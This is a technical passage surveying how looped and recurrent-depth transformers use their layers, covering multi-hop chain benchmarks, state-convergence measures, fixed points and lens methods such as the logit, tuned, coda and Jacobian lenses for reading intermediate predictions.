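The number of steps in a task can be misleading, as an earlier version of the experiment shows. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to solve chains of 80, even one trained with only four loops, or 16 virtual layers. Kohli and colleagues then took a 60-hop question and replaced the model's internal states, one at a time, with states from an unrelated question. Only replacements near the end of the chain made much difference to the answer. Relations in that version could send several entities to the same entity, so the last few relations nearly determined the answer, just as the multipliers 5 and 2 do above. The researchers rebuilt the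 task so that no relation sends two entities to the same one. The limits of 13 to 24 hops come from this stricter version.

Another of their experiments suggests that the number of layers isn't all that matters. They compared an ordinary eight-layer model with a looped model that ran four layers twice, using two-hop questions that combined facts the models had only learned separately. The ordinary model failed completely, however long it was trained, and the looped model succeeded. This is probably because an ordinary model may store a fact only in its early layers, which it has already passed through when it needs the fact for the second hop. A looped model runs the same layers again and can look the fact up then.

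### Checking that the model takes the steps

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside looped models to see whether they work through the chain. They distinguished the number of steps in the problem, which they call the task horizon H, from the number of loops, K, because a loop need not correspond to a step. They compared two designs, both trained on chains of up to 11 hops. One re-injects the input and matches the number of loops to the length of the problem. The other follows Kohli and colleagues and sets the number of loops separately.

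In the matched design, one position holds the current entity, and each loop applies the next relation to it. In the other design, the entity reached after hop k appears at the position of the kth relation, and each loop computes the entities for the next one or two positions.

To test this account of the matched design, Liang and colleagues replaced the state that held the current entity with the corresponding state from another question. If the model works hop by hop, it should then apply the original question's next relation to the other question's entity. At hop 14, beyond the training range, it did so in 95 percent of cases. This is much stronger evidence than a correct final answer, because a model that used a shortcut would not be expected to produce that particular result.

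Both designs break down on longer chains even when they have enough loops. On chains of 29 hops, the matched model got only 5.5 percent of hops 12 to 19 right. Replacing the state that held the current entity with the one from a shorter version of the same chain raised this to 83.6 percent, so the model could still do the hops, but its state had become unusable.

Since the models rarely recover from an error, mistakes add up. If each hop fails with probability h, the model gets through H hops without a mistake with probability

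(1 − h)^H

With an error rate of 5 percent per hop, the chance of solving the whole chain falls to one half between 13 and 14 hops. With an error rate of 1.25 percent, it falls to one half at 55 hops. A model can therefore quadruple the chain length it solves half the time by making fewer mistakes, as long as it already has enough depth for the longer chain.

Some models also reach correct answers without any visible trace of the early steps. One of the tasks uses the same update rule as the worked example, but with the remainder after division by M in place of the last digit. The matched design extended to longer chains for every non-prime M the researchers tried. Among the primes, it did so for 11 but not for 19 or 29. When M is not prime, some multipliers merge different values, as 5 and 2 do for last digits, so the model can answer correctly without tracking the whole chain. With M =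 50, it gave correct answers even though Liang and colleagues could clearly read the correct intermediate values only near the end. The early values might have been present in a form their method couldn't read, but a shortcut seems the simpler explanation.

### A task where settling is a failure

Many looped models tend towards a fixed point, and for a question with a single answer this is usually what the developers want. It's the wrong behavior if every loop has to carry out a new step. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied a case of this kind, a cellular automaton called Rule 30. It starts from a row of cells, here 64, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value:

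new cell = left neighbor XOR (cell OR right neighbor)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The automaton is chaotic, so one wrong cell soon makes many others wrong. Kavuncu and Hafez trained tiny models to perform one step per loop for up to 12 steps and then ran them for longer. If a model's state stops changing, the model has failed, because the correct row keeps changing.

The plain looped model learned the 12 steps but lost the thread somewhere between steps 18 and 31, depending on the run. By step 60 it got no rows completely right. Re-injecting the input didn't help, which makes sense because each new row depends on the current row and not on the first one. What did help was to shrink the carried state slightly at each loop:

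h(i+1) = 0.9 h(i) + F(h(i))

F is again what the layers add. In the plain model the factor is 1, so an error in a part of the state that the layers don't change stays at full size. With a factor of 0.9, a small error halves in about 6 loops instead of 39. All five runs with this change were still almost perfect at step 60, with an average of 99.6 percent of rows completely right.

The change added no layers, loops or weights, so a lack of depth can't explain the plain model's failure. The successful runs are good evidence that the model works step by step, because there is little reason to expect a shortcut that fits 12 steps to give exact rows at step 60.

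### Long arithmetic chains in large models

Outside testers can't change the number of loops in a commercial model or look at its internal states, so they have to make the chain longer until the model fails. LatentMathBench, which appeared in September 2026, does this with randomly generated updates to four variables, such as b = b − d or d = d // a, where // is division rounded down. The model has to reply with only the final value of one variable. The model's score is the chain length at which it is right half the time. GPT-6 Astra has no setting to turn reasoning off, so LatentMathBench told it not to reason and checked that OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens.

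Astra's length was about 4 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and 7 times that of GPT-4. The creator then noticed that Astra could predict the result of some long single-variable chains without doing all the steps. Multiplication and rounded division can turn different values into the same one, which makes such shortcuts possible. Two new versions avoid these operations: one uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra was still ahead of the others by a factor of about 3.

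OpenAI says that Astra's computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, so a sevenfold lead needs explaining. The benchmark's creator suspects a hidden route from the late loops at one token to the early loops at the next, which would let depth grow with the length of the prompt. Nothing public confirms this, and it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statements.

There are more ordinary explanations. GPT-4 may leave most of its layers idle on these chains. If Astra has twice the depth and does seven times as many steps, it only needs to use 3.5 times as large a share of its layers as GPT-4 does. Astra may also make fewer mistakes per step, which can lengthen the chain with no change in depth. Swaps are also easy to combine in pairs, and a model that did so would need less than two extra rounds to handle a chain three times as long. Mixing XOR with addition makes this harder,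 because two combined steps no longer reduce to one simple rule, so that version is probably the better test. Even there, a chain three times as long does not necessarily require three times as much sequential work.

### Chains of facts

Rohan Subramani tested the same two models on chains of facts instead of arithmetic. Several of the 24 questions are versions of the same question with different numbers of hops. In the shortest version, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

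| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. These figures are rough because each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, which measures how reliably the model answers that question rather than questions of that length in general. A model may also be able to skip some hops. For example, few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could guess the inventor without working out the river. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions but thinks it unlikely for most.

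Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the test questions in training, but gave up that idea after the model did well on newly invented ones. Another hypothesis is that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. The two-hop experiment by Kohli and colleagues shows that this can happen in a small model, but it is unclear whether it explains Astra, whose looping remains unconfirmed. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Subramani objects that this explanation doesn't identify a mechanism. That seems right, although better recall of each fact would also raise the score on a long chain.

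### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Most real tasks don't come with a step count. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues use the time a person needs as a substitute. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and puzzles, without letting the models reason in writing before answering. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human solving time. The model's time horizon is the human solving time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

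GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019 (the 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days). As a check, the team replaced human time with the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

Neither measure counts sequential steps. A question can take a person three minutes because it requires many dependent steps or because it requires checking many independent cases, which a model can do in parallel. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a model may have memorized what a person would have to work out. Another AI model estimated the human times for some questions. Conversely, forcing a reasoning model to answer instantly may be so unlike its training that it does worse than it could.

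GPT-6 Astra's results show that the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to the number of steps it requires. When researchers ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, it scored 98 percent or more on ten, which left too few hard questions to fit a reliable curve. Their best guess for its time horizon was 15 to 40 minutes, but this relied on adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them. Yet Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong.

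Astra's scores also rose on some benchmarks when the researchers added meaningless counting tokens to the prompt. On competition mathematics, adding 500 tokens raised the score from 77 to about 89 percent. Since extra prompt tokens add only parallel computation in an ordinary transformer, the horizon probably measures something other than depth, at least in part.

The same project tried to relate the horizon to depth directly, using models with published weights. A doubled horizon went with only about 1.3 times as many layers, but the team has little confidence in the exact number because the experiment had several confounders. For example, models with more layers usually also have more weights and more training, and either could lengthen the horizon. If the figure is right, a model with twice the layers has a horizon about six times as long. Depth alone could produce that only if the shallower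 model did not use most of its layers or if human time grew much faster than the number of steps.

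## Measuring how far the internal state moves

Tests that use chains of known length require specially written questions. On ordinary text, a tester can record the model's internal state after every layer or loop and measure how much it changes. This takes only one run, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The measurement shows that the state moves, which is the weakest of the four senses of use. It can also show that later steps are idle, but only in one special case.

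### Four measures

All the measures treat the state as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Its length, or norm, is written ‖h‖ and equals the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

1. *Relative update size*, ‖F_l(h(l))‖ / ‖h(l)‖, is the length of what a layer adds, divided by the length of the state it adds it to.
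2. *Cosine between update and state* is positive if the layer strengthens what the state already contains, negative if it removes some of it, and zero if it writes in a new direction.
3. *Change between successive loops*, ‖s(i) − s(i−1)‖ / ‖s(i−1)‖, compares the state after a loop with the state one loop earlier. Some researchers leave out the division.
4. *Distance to a late reference*, for example ‖s(i) − s(128)‖, compares each state with the one at the end of a long run.

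Some researchers also report the cosine between the states before and after a step, but this can be close to 1 even when the step changes the model's answer. Suppose the state is (100, 0) and a layer adds (0, 10). The new state is (100, 10), and its cosine with the old state is 0.995. Now suppose the output matrix scores "Paris" at 0.05 times the first number and "Rome" at the second number. Before the update, "Paris" leads by 5 to 0. Afterwards, "Rome" leads by 10 to 5, so the update changes the answer. If the output matrix and all later layers don't use the second number, the same update has no effect on the output. In both cases, the cosine is 0.995 and the relative update size is 10/100, or 0.1.

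A large update can also leave the prediction unchanged. Adding (100, 0) to the original state doubles its length and moves it ten times as far as before. But most models rescale the state to a standard length before computing a prediction from it, so the prediction at that point would stay the same.

### Smaller updates in the second half

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied the first two measures to Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary 80-layer model, using ten GSM8K questions. Relative update size was fairly steady through the first half of the model. It dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

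Some decline in relative update size is normal, because the residual stream gets longer as layers add to it. If every layer added an update of the same length at right angles to the state, the state's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers, and the relative update size at layer l would be about 1/√l. Layers could compensate by producing longer updates, but most developers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages this. Still, 1/√l falls only from 0.16 at layer 40 to 0.11 at layer 80, which is too gradual to explain a sudden drop midway through the network.

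The cosine similarity between each layer's update and the state changed at the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, then largely negative until the middle of the model, which suggests that the layers with negative values were erasing features. From the middle onwards it was positive, which suggests that the later layers strengthen features already in the state.

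Csordás and colleagues point out that this interpretation has limits. If the state is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−4, 4), the cosine between them is −0.71. From the cosine alone, the layer seems only to have erased something, but it also wrote just as much in a new direction. Models also probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and strengthening one disturbs others.

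The later half of Llama's layers make small updates but still affect its predictions. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers (an experiment covered in a later section), the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped early ones. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters showed a similar drop in update size, but updates stayed steadier in Qwen 3 14B, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

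Similar patterns appear outside language. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 models of protein sequences from seven families. In most families, neighboring late layers had very similar states. In the ESM3 family, the most similar layers were at the beginning.

### Loops that settle and loops that drift

In a looped model, researchers can test whether the state stops moving altogether. In the 128-loop runs mentioned earlier, which used 256 GSM8K questions, Blayney and colleagues also measured the distance to the state after the last loop. They tested Huginn, Ouro-1.4B, a one-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop through its middle layers, and Parcae, a 770-million-parameter model whose design limits how much of the old state carries over into the next loop.

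This distance has to reach zero at loop 128 even if the state never settles, so what matters is how early it falls. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, it fell quickly and stayed low. Ouro's state kept drifting for the whole run.

The third measure, change between successive loops, would have given a different impression. Blayney and colleagues found that this change shrank to a low level even in Ouro. But shrinking steps can still add up to a large distance. Suppose a state moves in a straight line by 1 unit in the first loop, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. At loop 64 the step is only 0.016 units, but the next 64 loops move the state another 0.69 units, and the total distance grows without limit. If each step were instead half the previous one, all the steps after any given loop would add up to no more than that loop's step.

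Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so its drift at loop 60 is weak evidence about the loops people run. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment that provides better evidence. Normally, when a model processes a new token, each loop reads what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. The experimenters instead made every loop read what the final loop had stored. This should make little difference if states settle early. It hardly changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but it wrecked Ouro's, even with only four loops.

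Ratios and cosines can also make a state look converged when it isn't. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random, untrained weights. In one design without re-injection, the cosine between the state and its late reference was high because the state's length was growing without limit, which made whatever each loop added negligible by comparison. For example, if a state gains 10 units in the same direction at every loop, its length after 50 loops is 500, and the next loop changes it by only 2 percent. After 1,000 loops the change is 0.1 percent, but the state is still moving 10 units per loop. Plotting the norm and the undivided distance reveals the problem. Unlimited growth can't explain Ouro's drift, because Ouro normalizes its state after every loop, though the state's direction can still keep changing.

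A few of Huginn's tokens don't settle either. Its developers had noticed that some states move in a circle, called an orbit, or slide steadily in one direction. Step size alone doesn't show how far an orbiting state has moved, because a state that takes equal steps in a plane and turns 60 degrees after each one is back where it started after six loops. Blayney and colleagues found orbits or slides in about 0.02 percent of tokens, and in 0.14 percent when a long description of Huginn's personality came before the question.

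The test behind these percentages is lenient. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90 percent of the loops. A state can meet the 0.95 threshold with a sideways component almost a third as long as the state, three times as large as the one that changed "Paris" to "Rome" above. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend on such settings, though non-settling tokens were rare under all the settings they tried.

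### Moving layers in a motionless loop

The layers inside a loop can each move the state a long way while the loop as a whole moves it nowhere. Take a loop of two layers that works on a single number. Layer A halves the number and adds 10, and layer B subtracts 8. Starting from 0, the state develops like this:

| Loop | After layer A | After layer B | Change over the whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
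| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 11.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 12 | 4 | 0 |

In the limit, layer A raises the number from 4 to 12 and layer B lowers it back to 4. Layer A's relative update size is 2, far larger than a typical layer's, yet each loop ends exactly where it began.

Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. They proved that whenever a whole loop leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer inside the loop is also the same every time. In the example, layer B turns 12 into 4 and layer A turns 4 back into 12, so 12 is a fixed point for a loop that starts after layer A. In the trained models that settled, the state followed the same closed path in every loop. Blayney and colleagues also proved that if the state reaching a layer changes only slightly from one loop to the next, the layer's attention pattern can change only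 slightly too.

A tester who treats 16 loops of 4 layers as 64 separate layers may therefore measure large updates until the end of a run, even if the run settled long before. The right comparison is between states at the same point in successive loops. The effect of removing computation also depends on which part is removed. Once the example has converged, skipping a whole loop changes nothing, but skipping the last execution of layer B gives 12 instead of 4.

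### Why re-injection makes the state settle

Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama all re-inject the encoded prompt at every loop, and Ouro does not. A simplified version with one number shows why this matters:

s(i+1) = a · s(i) + e

Here e is the encoded prompt and a is the share of the old state that carries over. With a = 0.5 and e = 10, a state that starts at 0 goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and approaches 20. A state that starts at 100 goes to 60, 40, 30 and also approaches 20. With a different prompt, e = 6, the state approaches 12. Each loop halves the influence of the starting point but adds the prompt again, so where the state settles depends on the prompt and not on where it started.

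Without the e term, a state with a = 0.5 shrinks to zero whatever the prompt. With a = 1, as in a plain residual stream, the state retains information about the prompt. But nothing pulls it towards a particular value, and errors persist, as they do in the plain Rule 30 model.

In a real model, a is a matrix, and the simplified system converges only if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication scales the slowest-fading direction in the long run. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and 0.24 in Huginn. The Huginn value is less informative because Huginn normalizes its residual stream, so the simplified formula doesn't hold for it. The formula also omits the nonlinear part of the layers, so a value below 1 doesn't guarantee convergence even where the formula applies.

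They tested the idea more directly by training small Parcae-style models with a carry-over factor set by hand. Training used 8 loops on average and at most 16. With a factor of 0.25, predictions stayed equally good far beyond 16 loops. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside the range used in training. None of the untrained 12-layer designs settled without re-injection. Most settled when it was added, but those with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps stayed unstable.

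*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a more general reason why loops without re-injection do badly. For almost all settings of the weights, such a loop has only a countable set of isolated fixed points. The weights alone determine where these points are, so the prompt can only influence which one the state falls into. Training can't easily improve that choice, because near an attracting fixed point the effect of the starting state on the final state fades exponentially with the number of loops. With re-injection, the positions of the fixed points can depend on the prompt.

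Labovich compared loops with and without re-injection on chess problems, sudoku and running totals of bits. On the last task, the models were trained on 32 bits and tested on 512, and every version without re-injection scored zero. These versions did better on chess and sudoku, but on the harder problems they always scored far below the models with re-injection.

The training method also affects how stable a model is when it runs for extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters at exactly five loops, with re-injection, and then ran them for 64 loops. When the training signal had passed through all five loops, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 25 percent. When it had passed through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2 percent. They argue that a model trained the second way has to produce a good prediction from whatever state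 it has reached, which favors states that another loop leaves unchanged. These more stable models were slightly worse at the five loops they had trained on, so a model whose state settles is not necessarily better at its normal depth.

### Tokens settle at different loops

The convergence results so far are averages over tokens. Huang and colleagues also tracked individual tokens in their own 100-million-parameter model, which follows Huginn's design. They counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2 percent on every remaining loop up to loop 32. Tokens in the same text settled at different loops, and some later tokens settled before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its settling loop was only 0.14, and it ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 across the eight texts.

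In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a similar model with 57 million parameters, using eight loops on average. Logan recorded how far the state moved and the share of tokens whose predicted probabilities were still changing by more than a small threshold.

| Loop | Average change in the state | Tokens with changing predictions |
|---|---|---|
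| 2 | 24.7 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 7.85 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 2.60 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 1.52 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

Loop 7 noticeably changed the internal state for only a third of tokens, so most had settled by loop 6, but one in ten was still changing at loop 8. Blank spaces settled earliest on average and words latest. An average over all tokens would hide the slow ones, which may be the ones that need the extra loops.

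The model's prediction error was 3.202 after 8 loops and 3.203 after 16 or 32. Logan argues that the error stays flat because the model has finished computing, not because the loop is broken. The measurements support the view that loops beyond about 10 do almost nothing here. But "finished" only means that the state has stopped changing, which would also happen if the model had settled on a wrong answer.

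A token's state can also start changing again after it has stopped, if an earlier token is still changing and passes new information to it. In a chain of facts, for instance, the last token's state might stay the same for several loops until the model has computed an intermediate result at an earlier token. To be sure that a token has settled for good, one has to check every token before it as well.

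### What a still state proves

If one loop leaves the state of every token exactly unchanged, the model could skip all further loops and give the same answer with the same probabilities. Each further loop would run the same weights on the same state with the same re-injected prompt, so it would produce the same state again. This holds only if nothing else differs between loops, so it fails if the model receives a loop number or fresh random noise each time.

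The argument applies only to the loops after the state reaches a fixed point, and the earlier loops may have been essential to reach it. The argument also doesn't show that the result is good. As Labovich notes, a model that sends every prompt to the same state converges perfectly but is useless. Some tasks, like the cellular automaton in the previous section, require a new state at every loop, so a model that reaches a fixed point fails at them.

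Fixed points also help explain the "Tokyo" experiment described earlier, in which Huginn's answer changed when researchers swapped the re-injected prompt at a late loop. In the one-number example, a state that has settled at 20 stays there as long as e is 10, so skipping a loop makes no difference. If someone changes e to 6, the state moves to 12. A loop can therefore leave the state unchanged in normal operation and still change it when someone alters the re-injected prompt.

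In practice, models usually come close to a fixed point without reaching it exactly, so the proof no longer applies. A small change in one loop can lead to a large change over later loops. For example, if each loop multiplies some part of the state by 1.5, a value of 0.001 grows by only 0.0005 in the next loop but is close to 1 after 17 loops.

A tester can rule this out by showing that every loop brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor κ, which must be below 1. The distance left to the fixed point is then at most

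κ / (1 − κ) × the length of the last step

For κ = 0.5, the state can move at most one more step length. For κ = 0.99, it can move up to 99 more, so it may still be far from settling even after a tiny step. The tester must also show that the leading answer is far enough ahead that the remaining movement can't overturn it. Few studies establish both the limit on movement and a sufficient lead. Huang and colleagues state that their measurements don't establish that the loop shrinks distances everywhere.

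*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) provides direct evidence that stopping when the steps get small can make predictions worse. The researchers looped three groups of layers in a small 12-layer model. Steps became much shorter within 5 to 10 loops, but their direction kept changing, so the state followed a spiral. Stopping each loop once its step length fell below a threshold made predictions worse at thresholds above 0.001 and much worse at 0.01.

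Pappone and colleagues had better results with a rule that stops when two consecutive updates are nearly the same. It caused almost no loss at the same thresholds. But it would also stop when the state drifts in a straight line at constant speed, because the updates are then identical, so it isn't a general test for idle loops either.

Even when later loops are idle at run time, they may have been useful in training. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built models in which ordinary layers make a first guess and a smaller network refines it repeatedly until it nears a fixed point, where it hardly changes. As training went on, the first guess moved closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could remove the refinement from the trained model with little loss. Without the refinement during training, the ordinary layers might never have learned to guess so well.

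Neither large nor small movement of the internal state proves whether a model is using the extra depth. In Logan's model, predictions were still changing for 96 percent of tokens at loop 4, but the next four loops lowered the prediction error only from 3.217 to 3.202.

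## Reading out intermediate predictions

A tester can check whether a model revises its answer along the way by applying a lens to the state after each layer or loop and comparing the resulting prediction with the final one. Measuring how far the state moves isn't enough to show this. The comparison also gives the settling depth, the first layer or loop at which the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one.

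Most models learn to produce words only from their last state, so using a lens on earlier states requires an assumption about how to interpret them. If that assumption is wrong, the lens can miss an answer that a layer contains, or make a layer appear to have produced an answer that it only rearranged.

### The logit lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one ("logit" is another word for a score):

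1. Record the residual stream h(l) at the token whose next word the model is predicting.
2. Normalize it, as the model does with its last state. Many models divide the vector by its root mean square.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W, which gives every word a score.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

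As a formula:

p = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Suppose the state is (1, 7) and the vocabulary has three words. The root mean square of 1 and 7 is 5, so normalizing gives (0.2, 1.4). The output matrix scores "Paris" at twice the second number, "Rome" at the sum of the two numbers and "the" at the first number. The scores are therefore 2.8, 1.6 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 73, 22 and 5 percent.

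The last state equals h(l) plus everything the remaining layers add. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that the logit lens assumes these additions sum to zero. They use the lens anyway because they want to know how close a state is to one that already gives the answer, not what the state will become after more processing.

The assumption fails if, for example, the state is (7, 1) and a later layer swaps the two numbers by adding (−6, 6). The model still predicts "Paris" at 73 percent, but before the swap the lens shows "Rome" at 47 percent and "Paris" at 14 percent. A tester would conclude that the later layer corrected a wrong answer, when it only moved the right answer to where the output matrix could use it.

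*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports failures of the logit lens in real models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so consistently biased toward certain words that its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

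### The logit lens on Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and compared each readout with the final prediction. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, and the overlap between the top five words in each. Around the middle of the network, the divergence started to fall and the overlap started to rise sharply. The layers' updates also get smaller there and begin to strengthen what the state already contains. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the next word.

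The later layers revise the prediction, so they aren't idle by that test. It is harder to tell whether they only refine it, because the readout has to match the final prediction at the last layer whatever the layers do. A layer that completes a new step of a calculation also brings the readout closer to the final answer.

The result is weaker evidence about the first half, where the lens may not work. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives an idea of how much the logit lens can miss. In the middle layers of the paper's model, the logit lens found the right word 5 to 8 percent of the time, while a lens with one learned matrix per layer found it 30 to 36 percent of the time. The learned lens also showed the model starting to work out one kind of answer six layers earlier than the logit lens did.

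Predictions don't always improve in later layers either. Curth and colleagues gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. In every model, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in almost all of the models these words lost probability in the last layers. On the longest stories, the most probable word in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers was correct up to 50 percent of the time, but the final answer was correct only 10 percent of the time. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained to expect.

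### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the way states change between layers. It adds a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(A_l h(l) + b_l))

The vector b_l approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix A_l converts the state into the arrangement that the output matrix uses. In the example above, A_l would swap the two numbers. The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted A_l and b_l to bring the readouts on ordinary text as close as possible to the model's final predictions. The resulting lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

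The tuned lens assumes that one fixed conversion per layer suits all prompts. Its training target also causes a weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relates an objection from the inventors of the Jacobian lens that a tuned lens often jumps straight to the model's eventual answer and hides the concepts that lead to it. Suppose a model has to name the currency of a country shaped like a boot, and its middle layers have worked out "Italy". If "Italy" in those layers usually comes before "euro" in the output, the tuned lens can learn to turn "Italy" into "euro". The later layers would then look idle, although they still have to get from the country to the currency.

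The logit lens therefore tends to put the settling depth too late, and the tuned lens can put it too early.

### The coda lens and Huginn's sums

Huginn has two closing layers, C, between the loop and the output matrix. Lu and colleagues used them to build the coda lens (a coda is a closing section):

p = softmax(W · norm(C(norm(s))))

Here s is any state from inside the loop. The lens relies on the closing layers being able to decode it. This is a good assumption at the end of a loop, since the closing layers receive such states in normal use and Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops. The readout there is what the model would predict if it stopped after that loop. The assumption is weaker in the middle of a loop, because the closing layers never received such states in training.

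Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops on simple sums and told it to give only the answer. They then applied both lenses to the same states. These are some of the top words from their examples:

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer of the loop | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| After the fourth layer of the loop | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

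The two lenses contradicted each other in the same way across 100 sums. With the logit lens, the answer seems to vanish at every fourth layer and return at the next one, but the coda lens shows it most clearly at those fourth layers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output may look so different from the others because it has to serve both the closing layers and the next loop.

Next they looked for signs that Huginn solves arithmetic problems step by step. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that does so should reach 6 before 7. They selected 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. To avoid the contradictory readouts, they used each lens only at the layer where it worked best, which was the third for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens.

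Both results rose quickly towards the top of the word ranking in the first few loops. The final result generally ranked higher, although one would expect it to come second. On most sums the two changed places around loop 6, which Lu and colleagues think may indicate that the model was re-evaluating its answer.

Huginn could have produced these curves even if it worked step by step. When the model recognizes that the next word is a digit, all ten digits should move up together. Lu and colleagues used "the" as their comparison word, so they can't tell this general rise from a calculation. A digit that plays no part in the sum would have been a better comparison.

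Both steps may also happen within one loop. Kohli and colleagues found that each hop took about two layers in their small models, and each of Huginn's loops has four. A lens applied to only one layer per loop would not show the order of the steps. Averaging over 67 sums could also hide the order if the steps occur at different loops in different sums.

The intermediate result may also be at an earlier token. Lu and colleagues read only the last token of the prompt, but a model can work out 2 × 3 at the position of the "3" and fetch the result later. In one of the looped designs that Liang and colleagues studied, each intermediate result appeared at a different token. The model may also store the 6 in a form that neither lens can read.

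Lu and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out step-by-step reasoning. Finding a clear sequence of intermediate results wouldn't have proved it either. As Liang and colleagues point out, reading a result from a state doesn't establish that the model later uses it.

### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in a later state changes for each unit of a very small change to one number in an earlier state. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, averages these tables over many prompts and token positions:

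J_l = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h(l)

p = softmax(W · norm(J_l h(l)))

The target is usually the model's last state. In the swap example, J_l would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l leaves the state unchanged.

The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the final answer, so it is less likely to skip ahead to it. The average also includes effects on later tokens, so the lens shows words that the state makes the model more likely to write now or soon, even if the model never writes them. Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, to describe a sports match without naming the sport. As the model wrote about a boot hitting a "sphere", the Jacobian lens showed "football" at 54 percent in a middle layer. The logit lens showed only punctuation and fragments there, all with negligible probability.

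The lens relies on two assumptions. The first is that a state's effect on the output is roughly proportional to the state, which is true only for small changes. The second is that different prompts give similar Jacobians. If a change raises a score by 1 in half the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens shows no effect even though the state affects every answer.

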